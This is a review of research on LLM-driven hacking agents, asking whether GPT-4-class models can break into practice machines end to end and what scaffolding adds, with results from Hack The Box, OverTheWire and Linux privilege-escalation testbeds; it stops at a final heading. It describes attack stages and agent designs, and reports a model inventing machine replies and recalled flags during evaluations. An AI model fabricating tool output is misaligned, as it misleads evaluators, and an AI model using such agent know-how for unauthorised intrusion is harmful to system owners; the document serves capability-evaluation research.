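# Can GPT-4-class models hack end to end without extra scaffolding, and what does scaffolding add?

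## What the question means: the model, the terminal and the scaffolding

A hacking agent is a program that uses a large language model to break into a computer system step by step. The model writes a command, software runs it on a machine, and the output returns to the model as text. Most published work on such agents concerns penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. The model by itself only turns text into text. Scaffolding is the rest of the program, which prompts the model, runs its actions, stores its notes and selects the text it receives next.

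Research on these agents is new. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) found 2 papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025. In April 2024, Timothée Chauvin judged that GPT-4 could not support a competent hacking agent, except perhaps with a great deal of added scaffolding, and that better models would arrive before such scaffolding was built. Whether he was right depends on what counts as GPT-4, hacking and scaffolding.

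### Which models

"GPT-4-class" has no standard definition. It loosely covers GPT-4 (which OpenAI released in March 2023), its successors GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, and models of similar ability from 2023 and 2024. The grouping partly reflects how people built the agents. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat GPT-4o as the generation for which developers optimised most existing systems.

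These models are weak at long tasks. The research non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes. About 71% of commercial penetration tests last a single week, according to *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The two figures are not strictly comparable, since METR's tasks are mostly software engineering and a week of testing consists of many short actions. Still, they give some reason to expect that GPT-4 would need help.

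In writing about agents, "base model" means the underlying model that the agent calls. Elsewhere in machine learning, it often means a model that has not yet had instruction training, but the GPT-4 that hacking agents call has already had that training.

### How much of an attack

An intrusion usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines exist and what software they run. The attacker then gains first access, using a software flaw or a stolen password to run commands on one machine. Privilege escalation turns an ordinary user account on that machine into full control of it. From there the attacker can move to other machines and finally reach the goal, such as copying a database. Security professionals use similar lists of stages, such as Lockheed Martin's seven-stage Cyber Kill Chain. In real attacks, the attacker often returns to reconnaissance after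 new privileges reveal more information.

An agent works end to end if it gets from first reconnaissance to the stated goal with no human choosing or correcting its steps. That goal can be small or large. In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the agent looks for a hidden string, the flag. Peng and colleagues point out that the target is typically one container running one service. A practice machine from a platform such as VulnHub or Hack The Box is a complete operating system, usually with several services, and the attacker starts outside it and works up to full control. In a network test, the agent must also reuse passwords and access rights from one machine on the next.

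Deng and colleagues count one to three steps in a typical exercise from XBOW, a set of 104 web challenges, and five to ten steps across several hosts in a successful attack on GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines. An agent could therefore complete XBOW exercises end to end and still fail on every machine in GOAD.

Some tests cover only part of an attack. In a privilege-escalation test, the agent starts with a user account, so success isn't evidence that it could have broken in. Other tests specify a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and measure whether the agent can exploit it. Both kinds of test help locate an agent's weaknesses, but they can't support a claim about whole attacks.

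### The levels of scaffolding

The lowest level of scaffolding involves hardly any software, because a person connects the model to the terminal. The model suggests a command, and the person types it and pastes the result back. The first version of PentestGPT, a well-known system from 2023, worked this way. He and colleagues say this setup lacks autonomous execution.

In a terminal loop, the model issues a command and a program, rather than a person, runs it and returns the output. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of budget. Because the model sees the result of each command, it can read an error message and fix a mistyped command, which it couldn't do if it had to write the entire attack in one go. In the simplest version, the model writes only commands, with no written reasoning between them.

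ReAct adds written reasoning, or chain of thought, to the loop. The model writes out its thinking, acts, reads the result and thinks again. The reasoning addresses the problem of commands that do not follow from the last output. It also makes the run longer, which matters because everything has to fit in one context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and security tools produce a lot of output.

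Memory and reflection address problems that arise as the context window fills. Deng and colleagues describe runs in which an agent found credentials during reconnaissance but had lost them by the time it needed to log in. A memory component stores these findings outside the window or condenses old output into summaries, which can drop important details. Reflection is a separate model call that analyses or summarises the latest result before the next action. It is meant to reduce misread output and repeated attempts at the same failing command.

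Even with all of this, an agent can pursue the wrong idea for fifty steps or keep scanning without ever attacking anything. A planner is meant to prevent this by keeping a list or tree of subtasks and choosing the next one. In the tree form, which Peng and colleagues describe in detail, the root is the target and each branch is a possible route. The planner marks nodes as completed, pending or failed, so that the agent can return to the last open branch after a dead end. Backtracking is harder with a plain list of phases.

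Multi-agent systems divide the work among several model calls with different roles, for example one that plans, one that runs commands and one that summarises. Each role has its own context window, which reduces the overload that a single window would face. But details get lost when one role hands work to another, and if the roles run in a fixed order, an early error can pass through the later ones uncorrected.

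Purpose-built attack tools are meant to prevent syntax errors in commands. The model outputs an intended action, such as scanning a network or trying a stolen password, and ordinary software translates it into working commands. Retrieval fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the prompt, which can supply knowledge the model lacks, including information newer than its training data. Builders can add either one to any of the earlier levels, so listing them last is partly a convention.

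He et al. describe the field's history in much the same order, from human relay to tool-using agents to multi-agent systems, and add a last phase in which developers train the model by rewarding successful attacks. This training changes the model itself, so its gains do not count as gains from scaffolding.

More elaborate scaffolding does not always make a better agent. When Peng and colleagues ran 13 specialised frameworks on one model, DeepSeek V3.2, two general-purpose coding agents with minimal instructions beat most of them. But DeepSeek V3.2 is much newer than GPT-4, and a weaker model may need scaffolding that a stronger one does not.

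Which failures matter most seems to depend on the length of the task. Deng and colleagues read the logs of 200 failed runs and attributed 42% to missing tools or knowledge and 58% to planning and memory. Tools and knowledge accounted for 68% of failures on the short XBOW exercises, while planning and memory accounted for 79% on GOAD. To test the first category, they gave PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. The exact split deserves some caution, because two researchers sorted the failures by reading the logs and the same paper presents a new planner that targets the larger category. The shift with task length is easier to believe, because a model has little to remember in a three-step exercise.

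### The arithmetic of long attacks

Suppose an attack takes twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of completing all twenty is 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12%. At 98% per step, it is 67%. Now suppose the agent stays at 90% but can retry each failed step once, and the retry also has a 90% chance of success, whatever caused the first failure. Both attempts at a step then fail only 1% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 82% of the time.

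Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, then *t* steps all succeed with probability *p* to the power of *t*, and this falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Small gains in reliability per step therefore allow much longer tasks. An agent has even odds of completing about 7 steps at 90% reliability, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that steps are independent, and that the agent never recovers from an error.

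Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work (measured in human minutes), doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should then be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long. Ord now thinks the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success curves cannot show whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as a declining rate.

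For hacking agents, the weakest assumption is probably that retries are independent. The same model makes the second attempt, with the same gaps in its knowledge and usually with the first failure still in its context. METR ran many of its tasks several times with the same agent. Zhao credits Nguyen and Fithian with observing that in 83% of these sets the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption in METR's standard model "certainly wrong". These runs repeated whole tasks, so they apply to retries of single steps only by analogy.

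Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out many steps in a row. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked for a running total, one word per turn, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. When they planted errors in the record of earlier turns, models did worse at turn 100 the more errors the record contained, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models trained to write long reasoning before they answer did not show this effect, but GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o have no such training. Adding numbers is very different from hacking, but METR's researchers have evidence from a closer case. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they compared 31 failed runs of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 with failed runs of a newer model. They report that the newer model adapted to mistakes much better, while older agents tended to repeat actions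 that had not worked.

In the example, the twenty-step attack succeeds 82% of the time with an independent retry, but only 36% of the time if the second attempt succeeds on half of the failed steps, and 19% if it succeeds on a fifth. Much of what scaffolding could add lies in raising the success rate from 19% toward 82%. Reflection and planning change what the model reads before it tries again, which may make the second attempt less like the first. Attack tools make each step more reliable or combine several steps into one.

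### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A test of what scaffolding adds has to change the scaffolding and keep everything else the same, including the exact version of the model. In Deng and colleagues' results, the same five agents solved between 27% and 39% of the XBOW exercises with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. Changing the model raised individual agents' scores by 6 to 15 percentage points, while the widest gap between any two agents on GPT-4o was 12 points. A paper that introduced a new agent and a new model together could therefore attribute the model's gain to the agent.

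Deng and colleagues conclude from the grid that scaffolding helps less as models improve, because the spread relative to the lowest score fell from 44% to 22.5%. But the gap in points only narrowed from 12 to 9, and much of the relative fall comes from a rise in the lowest score. The five agents also differ in many ways at once, so isolating the effect of one component, such as a planner, takes an ablation, in which researchers remove only that component and run the agent again.

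The number of attempts matters as much. Many papers report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time would solve it at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time, so one system's pass@5 is hard to compare with another's single-attempt score. Differences in token budgets also make systems hard to compare. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and companies charge by the token. Reflection and multi-agent designs make additional model calls, and a plain loop could spend the same money on more attempts.

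Hints need the same control because they can remove the hardest part of the search. A hint is information from outside the agent that points it to the right part of the target. A badly prompted baseline loop can also distort the result by making almost any scaffolding look good. Both sides of a comparison should therefore get a similar amount of elicitation, which is the effort to draw out a fixed model's full ability through prompting, tools, retries or light training. Some researchers express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would have improved the model by the same amount.

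### Public solutions in the training data

Players of security exercises often publish write-ups that explain the solution step by step. Language models train on large parts of the public internet, so a model's training data may include the solution to the exercise a researcher gives it. Researchers call this contamination. It inflates scores because the model may answer correctly by recalling the solution, and recall would not help against an unfamiliar system.

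In extreme cases, the model skips the attack. Peng and colleagues report that the developers of EnIGMA, a CTF agent, saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes write a command and then make up the machine's reply, occasionally including the correct flag. On one older set of exercises, 38.4% of runs contained such invented exchanges, and solutions leaked in 14.1%. Another group ran the same agent on an established set of exercises and in live competitions. According to He and colleagues, that comparison exposed 71 cases in which agents had recalled flags, and excluding them lowered the mean success rate by 29%.

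Researchers have several partial remedies for memorization. They can choose exercises or vulnerabilities published after the model's training cutoff, though the next model's training data will cover those too. They can hide the names of target machines, but the model may still have memorized the attack pattern. XBOW commissioned new challenges and kept them secret until release. One team left out Hack The Box because so many write-ups exist.

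A comparison of two kinds of scaffolding on the same model and exercises is partly protected from distortion by memorised solutions, because the model has memorised the same ones in both cases. The protection is weaker if the richer scaffolding includes web search or retrieval from a store of write-ups, since either can put the solution directly into the prompt.

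## GPT-4 with only a terminal on Hack The Box

Chauvin based his judgement on an agent he built in the summer of 2023, during a training programme for AI safety researchers. He connected GPT-4 to a terminal and had it attack practice machines on Hack The Box. He published the results in April 2024 as an informal write-up, after he moved on to other work.

### The agent and its results

The model was gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, with a context window of about 8,000 tokens. It ran commands on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard security tools. Chauvin's program ran the agent in a terminal loop, prompting GPT-4 to think before each command. The program ran outside the virtual machine, so GPT-4 could not read its code.

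Chauvin checked every command for safety before it ran and never found a dangerous one. He did not choose or correct the agent's steps, so a run can still count as end to end.

The instruction to think made the agent a simple form of ReAct. Because the agent used chain of thought from the start, its results can't show how GPT-4 would have done without it.

Chauvin tried GPT-4 on seven of the platform's roughly 300 machines. He chose machines rated easy but did not always check that an agent could solve them through a terminal. GPT-4 solved two, Blue and Legacy, at least once each, but solved none reliably. He believes it was about to solve another, Jerry, when he stopped the run by mistake. Chauvin kept improving the program between attempts and never collected enough runs to calculate a success rate. His best estimate was one success in a low single-digit number of tries, once the scaffolding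 was good enough.

GPT-4 solved two of seven machines, which is a very small sample. Even if the seven had been drawn at random from the easy machines, the 95% confidence interval for the share GPT-4 could solve would run from about 4% to 71%. The result is also a pass@*k* score, meaning a machine counts as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds, and *k* is unknown. Choosing easy machines and allowing repeated attempts both raise the figure, while bugs in a program only a few weeks old lower it.

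Public solutions probably helped too. Write-ups exist for the machines Chauvin used, and he did not get to try any that Hack The Box released after GPT-4's training cutoff. He treats contamination as a matter of degree, since a model may have learned how computers work, how a particular type of vulnerability works, or the full solution to one exercise. The larger the piece it has already seen, and the more often it saw it, the easier the task becomes. He thinks the pieces were fairly large in this case.

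He recorded one successful run, on Blue, a Windows 7 machine. GPT-4 used EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017, to run commands on it. The session took 5,200 tokens and cost $2.40. In this run, GPT-4 broke into a complete operating system from outside with very little scaffolding. But the attack was short and the weakness was one of the best known in the field, so the agent had few chances to lose track of the task.

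### Why a terminal is hard to connect

Chauvin found it easy to build the parts of the terminal loop that read the command from the model's reply and return the output. Running the command took much more work, because the program has to make the small decisions that a person at a keyboard makes constantly.

Some commands take a long time. The program can set a time limit, but that may cut off a slow scan the attack depends on. It could periodically query another language model about whether to keep waiting, although this becomes difficult if the command also produces a lot of output. A person would often open a second terminal and keep working there, for example to test a server running in the first. An agent needs to be able to do this too, and to interrupt or suspend a command that has gone wrong.

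Interactive programs cause a different problem. Many commands stop and wait for the user to type something before they finish. To the software running the loop, a program waiting for input looks much like one that is still working, and Chauvin found no clean way to tell them apart. He kept a list of known input prompts and asked a separate instance of GPT-4 whether the current command seemed to be waiting. That instance needed to know which program was running, which is hard to work out when one interactive program has started another. So even this minimal agent made extra model calls to manage the terminal, though these played no part in planning the attack.

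Long outputs also took up space in the 8,000-token context window, which Chauvin says filled up very quickly in any substantial session. The run on Blue used about two-thirds of the window, so a somewhat longer attack would have overflowed it.

The largest restriction was that GPT-4 could not see images or browse the web. Most Hack The Box machines involve a vulnerable website, and fetching a page as text often isn't enough to use the site. The version of GPT-4 that accepts images had not yet come out, so it couldn't use graphical security tools either. Chauvin started to write a text-based browser that gave GPT-4 summaries of web pages and let it press buttons and fill in fields. GPT-4 routinely invented commands for this tool even though the instructions listed the correct ones, and he ran out of time before it solved anything through the web. His sample of seven machines therefore doesn't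 represent the whole platform, since a terminal-only agent had little chance on most of the others.

### Failures of the model and failures of the program

Chauvin divided the failures into cognitive failures, scaffolding failures and mixtures of the two. Cognitive failures were mistakes in the model's reasoning. For example, GPT-4 might find the right vulnerability, try to exploit it the wrong way, and conclude from the error that the machine was not vulnerable. Scaffolding failures came from bugs and limits in his program, such as the browsing tool not supporting a web page element.

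In one failure caused by both the software and the model, GPT-4 had already broken into a machine and was looking for the flags. It tried to move into a folder with spaces in its name and list the contents in one command. Chauvin's program mishandled the command and returned a partial error. GPT-4 then tried variations of the same command until it ran out of tokens. Listing the folder by its full path, without moving there first, would have worked. Better software would have prevented the error, and a more capable model would probably have found a way around it.

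Scaffolding failures were the most common, though Chauvin gives no counts. His results are therefore a low estimate of what GPT-4 could do with a well-built terminal. He also uses "scaffolding" for two things, which complicates his conclusion. The failures he saw most often came from integration, the software that connects a model to a terminal or browser, but his judgement about GPT-4 concerns what he calls cognitive scaffolding, such as chain of thought or several models working together. He did not test cognitive scaffolding, apart from the instruction to think before each command. His view that GPT-4 would need a great deal of it is an informed guess from watching the model make basic mistakes.

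### Shell exercises on OverTheWire

OverTheWire is a website with free sets of security exercises called wargames. In Bandit, the easiest, a player logs in to a Linux server with a limited account and looks for the password to the next level, which might be in a hidden file, in encoded text or behind a network service on the same machine. These exercises are much smaller than a Hack The Box machine. They mostly test whether a model can use a shell, the text interface that a terminal gives access to, and an agent that can't is unlikely to manage a whole attack.

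In *Can Large Language Models Solve Security Challenges?* (August 2023), Anurin, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and two older OpenAI models 20 attempts at each of 13 Bandit levels. Each attempt allowed 30 exchanges with the shell. As in Chauvin's design, the prompt asked the model to write down its thoughts before each command, and the shell stayed open between commands. GPT-4 did best overall, solving the easier levels consistently but succeeding less often on the later ones. The researchers expected a human beginner to be able to solve all 34 Bandit levels.

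They had the same problem with slow commands as Chauvin. Their program waited only half a second for each reply, but printing the large data file on levels 8, 9 and 10 could take two seconds. A model that printed the file first and then wrote the correct command received leftover output from the first command and never received the answer. They roughly estimate that this spoiled 15, 12 and 10 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 20 attempts on those levels, and it affected the other models similarly, so the scores partly reflect the program's short wait rather than the models' ability.

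Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, ran GPT-4o on the same game with even less scaffolding. They prompted GPT-4o for the command alone, without explanation, which makes this a closer test of a terminal loop without written reasoning. GPT-4o solved 18 of 25 levels (72%) unaided. Their reported 80% success rate includes two more levels that it solved after hints about which number to look for in a file name. A human player could have worked this out from the level number, but the program had not given GPT-4o the level number, so the hints partly made up for a gap in the scaffolding.

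Of the 20 levels GPT-4o solved, including two with hints, 12 needed one command and none needed more than five. All five unsolved levels required several commands in a row. Bakker and Hastings also left out levels that their program could not support, most of which needed a shell that stays open. The 72% therefore overstates how well GPT-4o would have done on the full game with the same program.

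Bakker and Hastings's test includes all 13 levels that Anurin and colleagues used, and GPT-4o failed only one of them. In that level, the player has to unpack a file that was compressed many times in different formats. Anurin and colleagues show a run in which GPT-4 did this in 24 rounds, checking the format of each layer before unpacking it. At the start, it tried to create a folder and got an error because an earlier attempt had left one with the same name, so it chose another name and continued.

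GPT-4o failed even though its commands strongly resembled the correct solution. Bakker and Hastings's program ran every command in a new shell, so whenever the model moved to another folder, the next command started back in the home folder and the model lost track of its files. This small software detail seems to have mattered more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The comparison is not clean, since GPT-4o also had no room to write out its reasoning, but the folder resets are the simplest explanation.

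A better terminal would not have fixed every failure. In a different level, GPT-4o scanned the server for network services, narrowed the possibilities to a few, and then kept connecting to the same wrong one without trying the rest. Anurin and colleagues saw something similar in the models they tested, which tended either to find the right approach early or to stay with a wrong one. Successful attempts usually took only a few exchanges, and letting a failing attempt run longer rarely rescued it.

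Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2024), in *HackSynth*, tried to address this with more scaffolding. In their agent, one model call writes the next command and another keeps a running summary. GPT-4o had 20 rounds for each of 80 OverTheWire tasks, from Bandit and three other wargames. It solved 32, made up of 20 of the 35 general tasks and 12 of the 31 web tasks, but none of the 10 on cryptography or the 4 on attacking compiled programs. The web result suggests that Chauvin's point about browsing applies less to small exercises, where a player can often work from the text of a page.

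Their agent had no interactive terminal either. In an exercise from PicoCTF, another training site, it had to fix a formatting error in a short program. The agent tried to open a text editor, which its terminal could not support, and then corrected the file with an automatic formatting tool. The lack of an interactive terminal would have ended some runs, but it only added a step to this one.

On the PicoCTF exercises, GPT-4o also made better use of long runs than Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that led after three steps but fell behind as the runs continued. Muzsai and colleagues explain that stronger models were more likely to change approach once the summary recorded a failure. But they also saw the agent persist with whatever its first command had suggested, such as repeatedly decoding the same text. They did not run GPT-4o in a plain loop on these tasks, so we can't tell from their scores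 how much the summaries added.

### Chauvin's forecasts

The write-up contains five predictions that later evidence can test separately.

1. GPT-4 will not support a competent hacking agent without a lot of cognitive scaffolding, and perhaps not even then.
2. Smarter models, probably with better training for work as agents, will arrive before people have built that scaffolding.
3. Competent hacking agents will appear soon after the first agents with open-source setups that can successfully operate a desktop or web browser.
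4. Effective and reliable agents are likely by 2026, mostly because of more powerful models.
5. Once models can locate any point in an image accurately, scaffolding will shrink to taking a screenshot every few seconds and passing on the model's clicks and keystrokes.

Chauvin also made a rough guess that using more copies of the model for specialised subtasks could multiply the price of a run by about a hundred before the gains became too small to justify it. For Blue, that would raise the price from $2.40 to more than $200. The fastest human player broke into the same machine in two minutes, which would cost about $8 at $250 an hour. Longer sessions on harder machines could multiply the price by another hundred, which would bring a single run to $24,000. Chauvin warns that each factor could be ten times too high or too low.

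If that guess is right, an elaborate agent that costs a hundred times as much per run should be compared with a hundred runs of the simple one. If the simple agent solves a machine once in five independent tries, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in a hundred. To justify its cost, elaborate scaffolding would have to improve results on machines that the simple agent never solves, or in cases where an attacker gets only one chance.

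Two small tests on Hack The Box are relevant to the first forecast. *AutoPentest* (2025) describes an agent that combines GPT-4o with LangChain, a general framework for building agents. It reports that the agent performed about as well on three machines as ChatGPT-4o without the framework, with a slight advantage on one. *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (2025) describes a system with separate modules for planning, execution and summaries, with GPT-4o in the first two. The system worked through one easy machine autonomously, except for a search through files and directories during a password attack. Both results fit Chauvin's doubts about GPT-4-class models, but four machines are too few to show that heavier scaffolding would fail.

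There is better evidence for the forecast about 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which Chauvin co-wrote, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to build exploits rather than carry out a whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found significant improvement on simulations of multi-step attacks. The newer Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of single attempts on another set of end-to-end tasks that Epoch AI lists. So by June 2026 competent agents existed, but they were not yet reliable at long attacks.

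It is harder to establish whether better models were the main cause. The scores in the index come from different organisations, which used different numbers of attempts and token budgets, so the index cannot separate gains in the model from gains in elicitation. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026), Chauvin writes that models mostly failed to produce exploits for real targets at the beginning of 2026, and that Mythos Preview was very good at producing them. Such a large change within a few months, with the release of one model, favours his explanation, that the models improved, over a gradual improvement in scaffolding.

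The forecast about desktop and browser agents is hard to score because nobody has agreed on when such agents first counted as successful. The forecast about screenshots seems to have been wrong about how the field would develop. Coding agents with general tools, which beat most of the specialised frameworks in Peng and colleagues' comparison, work mainly with text, files and a terminal, so scaffolding for hacking could shrink without models needing to control a screen.

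## GPT-4-Turbo on Linux privilege escalation

Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023), in *Evaluating LLMs for Privilege-Escalation Scenarios*, came closer than Chauvin to testing a model with only a terminal, though they covered just one stage of an attack. They gave language models an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and checked whether they could become root, the account with full control. The figures below come from the journal version, *LLMs as Hackers* (2026), which covers GPT-4-Turbo, the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3.

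The study grew out of a small experiment in which Happe and Cito (2023, *Getting pwn'd by AI*) connected GPT-3.5 to one deliberately vulnerable machine in an endless loop. The model routinely gained root access. A single machine could not show which weaknesses a model can find, so the researchers built a larger testbed.

### Twelve machines and one loop

The testbed has twelve Debian Linux virtual machines, each secure apart from one planted weakness. On three of them, an ordinary user can run some program with root's rights. On a fourth, the user can start Docker containers, which are normally isolated from the rest of the system but here offer a way into it. On six others, root has the same password as the user, has the password "root", or has a password or login key stored where the user can find it. On the last two, the system's scheduler, cron, regularly runs a task as root that the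 user can tamper with.

All twelve are configuration mistakes rather than flaws in particular software versions. Happe and colleagues took them from online training courses, and two professional penetration testers thought the selection was representative of CTF exercises.

The researchers' program, hackingBuddyGPT, logs in to the machine and runs a single control loop. At each step, the prompt gives the model its user name, password and goal, along with what it has learned so far. The model can run a command or test a user name and password. The prompt includes an instruction to give only the command, without explanation. A run ends when the model becomes root or after 60 steps. In the standard setup, each prompt held at most 8,192 tokens, about the same as the context window of Chauvin's GPT-4.

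Bakker and Hastings also asked for commands alone, but on much shorter tasks. In the privilege escalation task, GPT-4-Turbo has to search a whole machine without knowing what kind of weakness it is looking for. This is the closest case to a terminal loop without written reasoning in which a GPT-4-class model attempts a task that long.

### Memory and guidance

Happe and colleagues tested two kinds of memory for the agent. In the simpler version, the program pastes the raw history of commands and outputs into each prompt and cuts it to fit the token limit. In the other, a second model call after every command takes the command, its output and the current list of facts about the machine, and writes a new list. This list replaces the history in the next prompt. The lists averaged 432 tokens.

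Happe and colleagues also varied the guidance. One option was a single hint per machine, which they wrote themselves. Most hints name only a type of weakness, such as a possible mistake in the rules about who can run what as root, but the hints for the two scheduled tasks name the exact file or folder. The researchers describe the hints as a stand-in for the checklists that professional testers work through. But the agent received only the entry that applied, whereas a tester also spends time on entries that lead nowhere.

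The other option needed no human knowledge of the machine. The program first ran an enumeration tool, a script that lists a system's settings and flags suspicious ones. A model call then condensed the output into three attack strategies, and the agent had 20 steps to pursue each. These strategies count as scaffolding here because the agent obtains them itself from the target, whereas the researchers' hints are outside information.

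| Machines solved, out of 12 | No guidance | Researchers' hint | Enumeration tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, raw history | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, rewritten facts | 8 | 10 | not run |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, raw history | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, rewritten facts | 2 | not run | not run |
| Llama 3 70B, raw history | 3 | 4 | not run |
| Llama 3 8B, raw history | 0 | 2 | not run |
| Professional tester | 9 | 11 | not run |

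With raw history and no guidance, GPT-4-Turbo solved 33% of the machines (4 of 12). The rewritten facts raised this to 66% (8 of 12), and facts and hints together raised it to 83% (10 of 12). With only 12 machines, the percentages look more precise than they are.

The agent also seems to have had only one run per machine in each setup, since Llama 3 8B solved nothing and used 720 steps, exactly twelve runs of 60 steps. With the rewritten facts, GPT-4-Turbo solved the same four machines as before and four more. If the fact list made no difference and any change in a machine's result was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight. The result therefore suggests that the list helped, but it is not strong evidence.

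Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) provide some independent support for the plain loop's score and for the effect of hints. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, which mainly ablates five scaffolding techniques on the same testbed, they reran the unmodified program with GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved five machines without hints and eight with them, given three tries at each machine but only 40 steps per try.

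### What the fact list added

The fact list improved results while lowering cost, so extra spending does not explain the gain. At July 2025 prices, a pass through all twelve machines cost $12.32 with the fact list and $21.81 with raw history. The agent with the fact list made two model calls per step instead of one, but its prompts were much shorter and it finished more machines early. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore run the agent with the fact list nearly twice as often.

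The gain may not have come from better memory. The prompt for the second call asked for a concise list of facts, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote more than that. On one machine, a command returned thirteen programs that run with root privileges. In its new "facts", the model noted that one of them was unusual and potentially exploitable, listed what to investigate next and suggested ways to attack. This is reflection in the sense used earlier, and it also lets the model reason in writing, which the main prompt doesn't allow. Happe and colleagues attribute the improvement to reflection.

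Another of their runs helps show the effect of memory alone. GPT-4-Turbo had its full context window of 128,000 tokens, so it could keep the raw history, and it made no second call. It solved eight machines, the same number as with the fact list. However, this run also raised the limit from 60 steps to 120, and one of the eight successes came at step 100. The other seven came by step 32, so the agent would have solved seven under the usual limit, compared with four with the small window.

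That suggests that remembering more could account for much of the improvement. But the raw-history agent still solved four machines when its window was cut from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens, which would be surprising if memory were the main obstacle. The fact-list agent solved six with the smaller window. The agent with the large window also solved a partly different set of machines from the fact-list agent. It found the login key and exploited one of the scheduled tasks, but missed the reused password. With one run per machine, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

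A large context window gave the same score at a high cost, $91.44 for the twelve machines. The agent used little of it, with prompts staying below about 17,000 tokens on all but one machine.

The fact list did not help the weaker models. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved two machines with or without it, and Llama 3 70B solved three without it and one with it. A model that misreads an output will write the mistake into the list and carry it into every later step. In this study, the additional scaffolding helped the strongest model most, whereas one would expect it to help weaker models most if it mainly made up for a lack of ability.

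Happe and colleagues also tried to give GPT-4-Turbo more knowledge by filling about half of its large context window with articles on privilege escalation from HackTricks, a public reference site. They chose articles that matched the planted weaknesses, which should help more than ordinary retrieval, where software can select irrelevant passages. Without hints, the agent solved five machines, fewer than it did with the same window and no articles. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4-Turbo had already learned the material.

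The researchers built the machines and avoided telltale host names, so GPT-4-Turbo could not have recalled a write-up of these particular machines from before the study. But the weaknesses come from standard courses, and the model had probably read many explanations of how to exploit them, so contamination is still a concern.

### What the hints added

Hints alone raised the score from four machines to eight, as did the fact list alone. Three of the four additional machines were the same: the reused password, the password in a text file and the password in the shell's record of old commands. The fact-list agent solved these in 30, 54 and 18 steps, while GPT-4-Turbo with a hint and raw history took 2, 3 and 5.

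The model could evidently carry out these attacks once it looked in the right place, and without a hint it spent most of its effort searching. The fact list helped it search for longer without losing track, while the hint removed most of the search. Because both helped with the search, their gains overlapped, and adding hints to the fact list raised the score only from eight to ten.

The comparison without hints, 33% against 66%, therefore measures what scaffolding adds. The 83% shows what the agent can do once an informed person or another tool has pointed it in the right direction.

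The enumeration tool was an attempt to automate the hints, but it helped much less than they did. With it, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each solved one more machine. Happe and colleagues say that the tool's output kept the agent "within the box", whereas their own hints prompted it to try new approaches, such as looking for passwords in files. A mixed setup, in which GPT-4-Turbo read the tool's output and GPT-3.5-Turbo carried out the attack, did better for its price. It solved five machines, as many as GPT-4-Turbo solved doing both jobs.

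### The human and the traditional tools

The human baseline is one professional with seven years of experience, who had about five minutes per machine and could use the internet and any tools. The tester solved nine machines (75%) without hints and two of the remaining three with hints, for a total of 91%. One of the nine successes is doubtful because the tester recognised a password from an earlier machine.

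GPT-4-Turbo with the fact list came within one machine of the tester on these figures, but the two worked under different limits. The model took about 1.5 seconds to write each command and about 20 seconds to update the fact list, so 60 steps would take about 21 minutes, not counting the time the commands took to run. The tester might have solved more machines in 21 minutes. The comparison supports little more than the claim that the model's results were in the same range as a hurried professional's.

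Even in the plain loop, GPT-4-Turbo did better than two existing programs that automate privilege escalation. Of the twelve machines, traitor solved two (16%) and pwncat-cs solved one (8%). Both programs try tricks that their developers programmed in advance, but most of the machines require reading something and drawing a conclusion from it.

### Where runs went wrong

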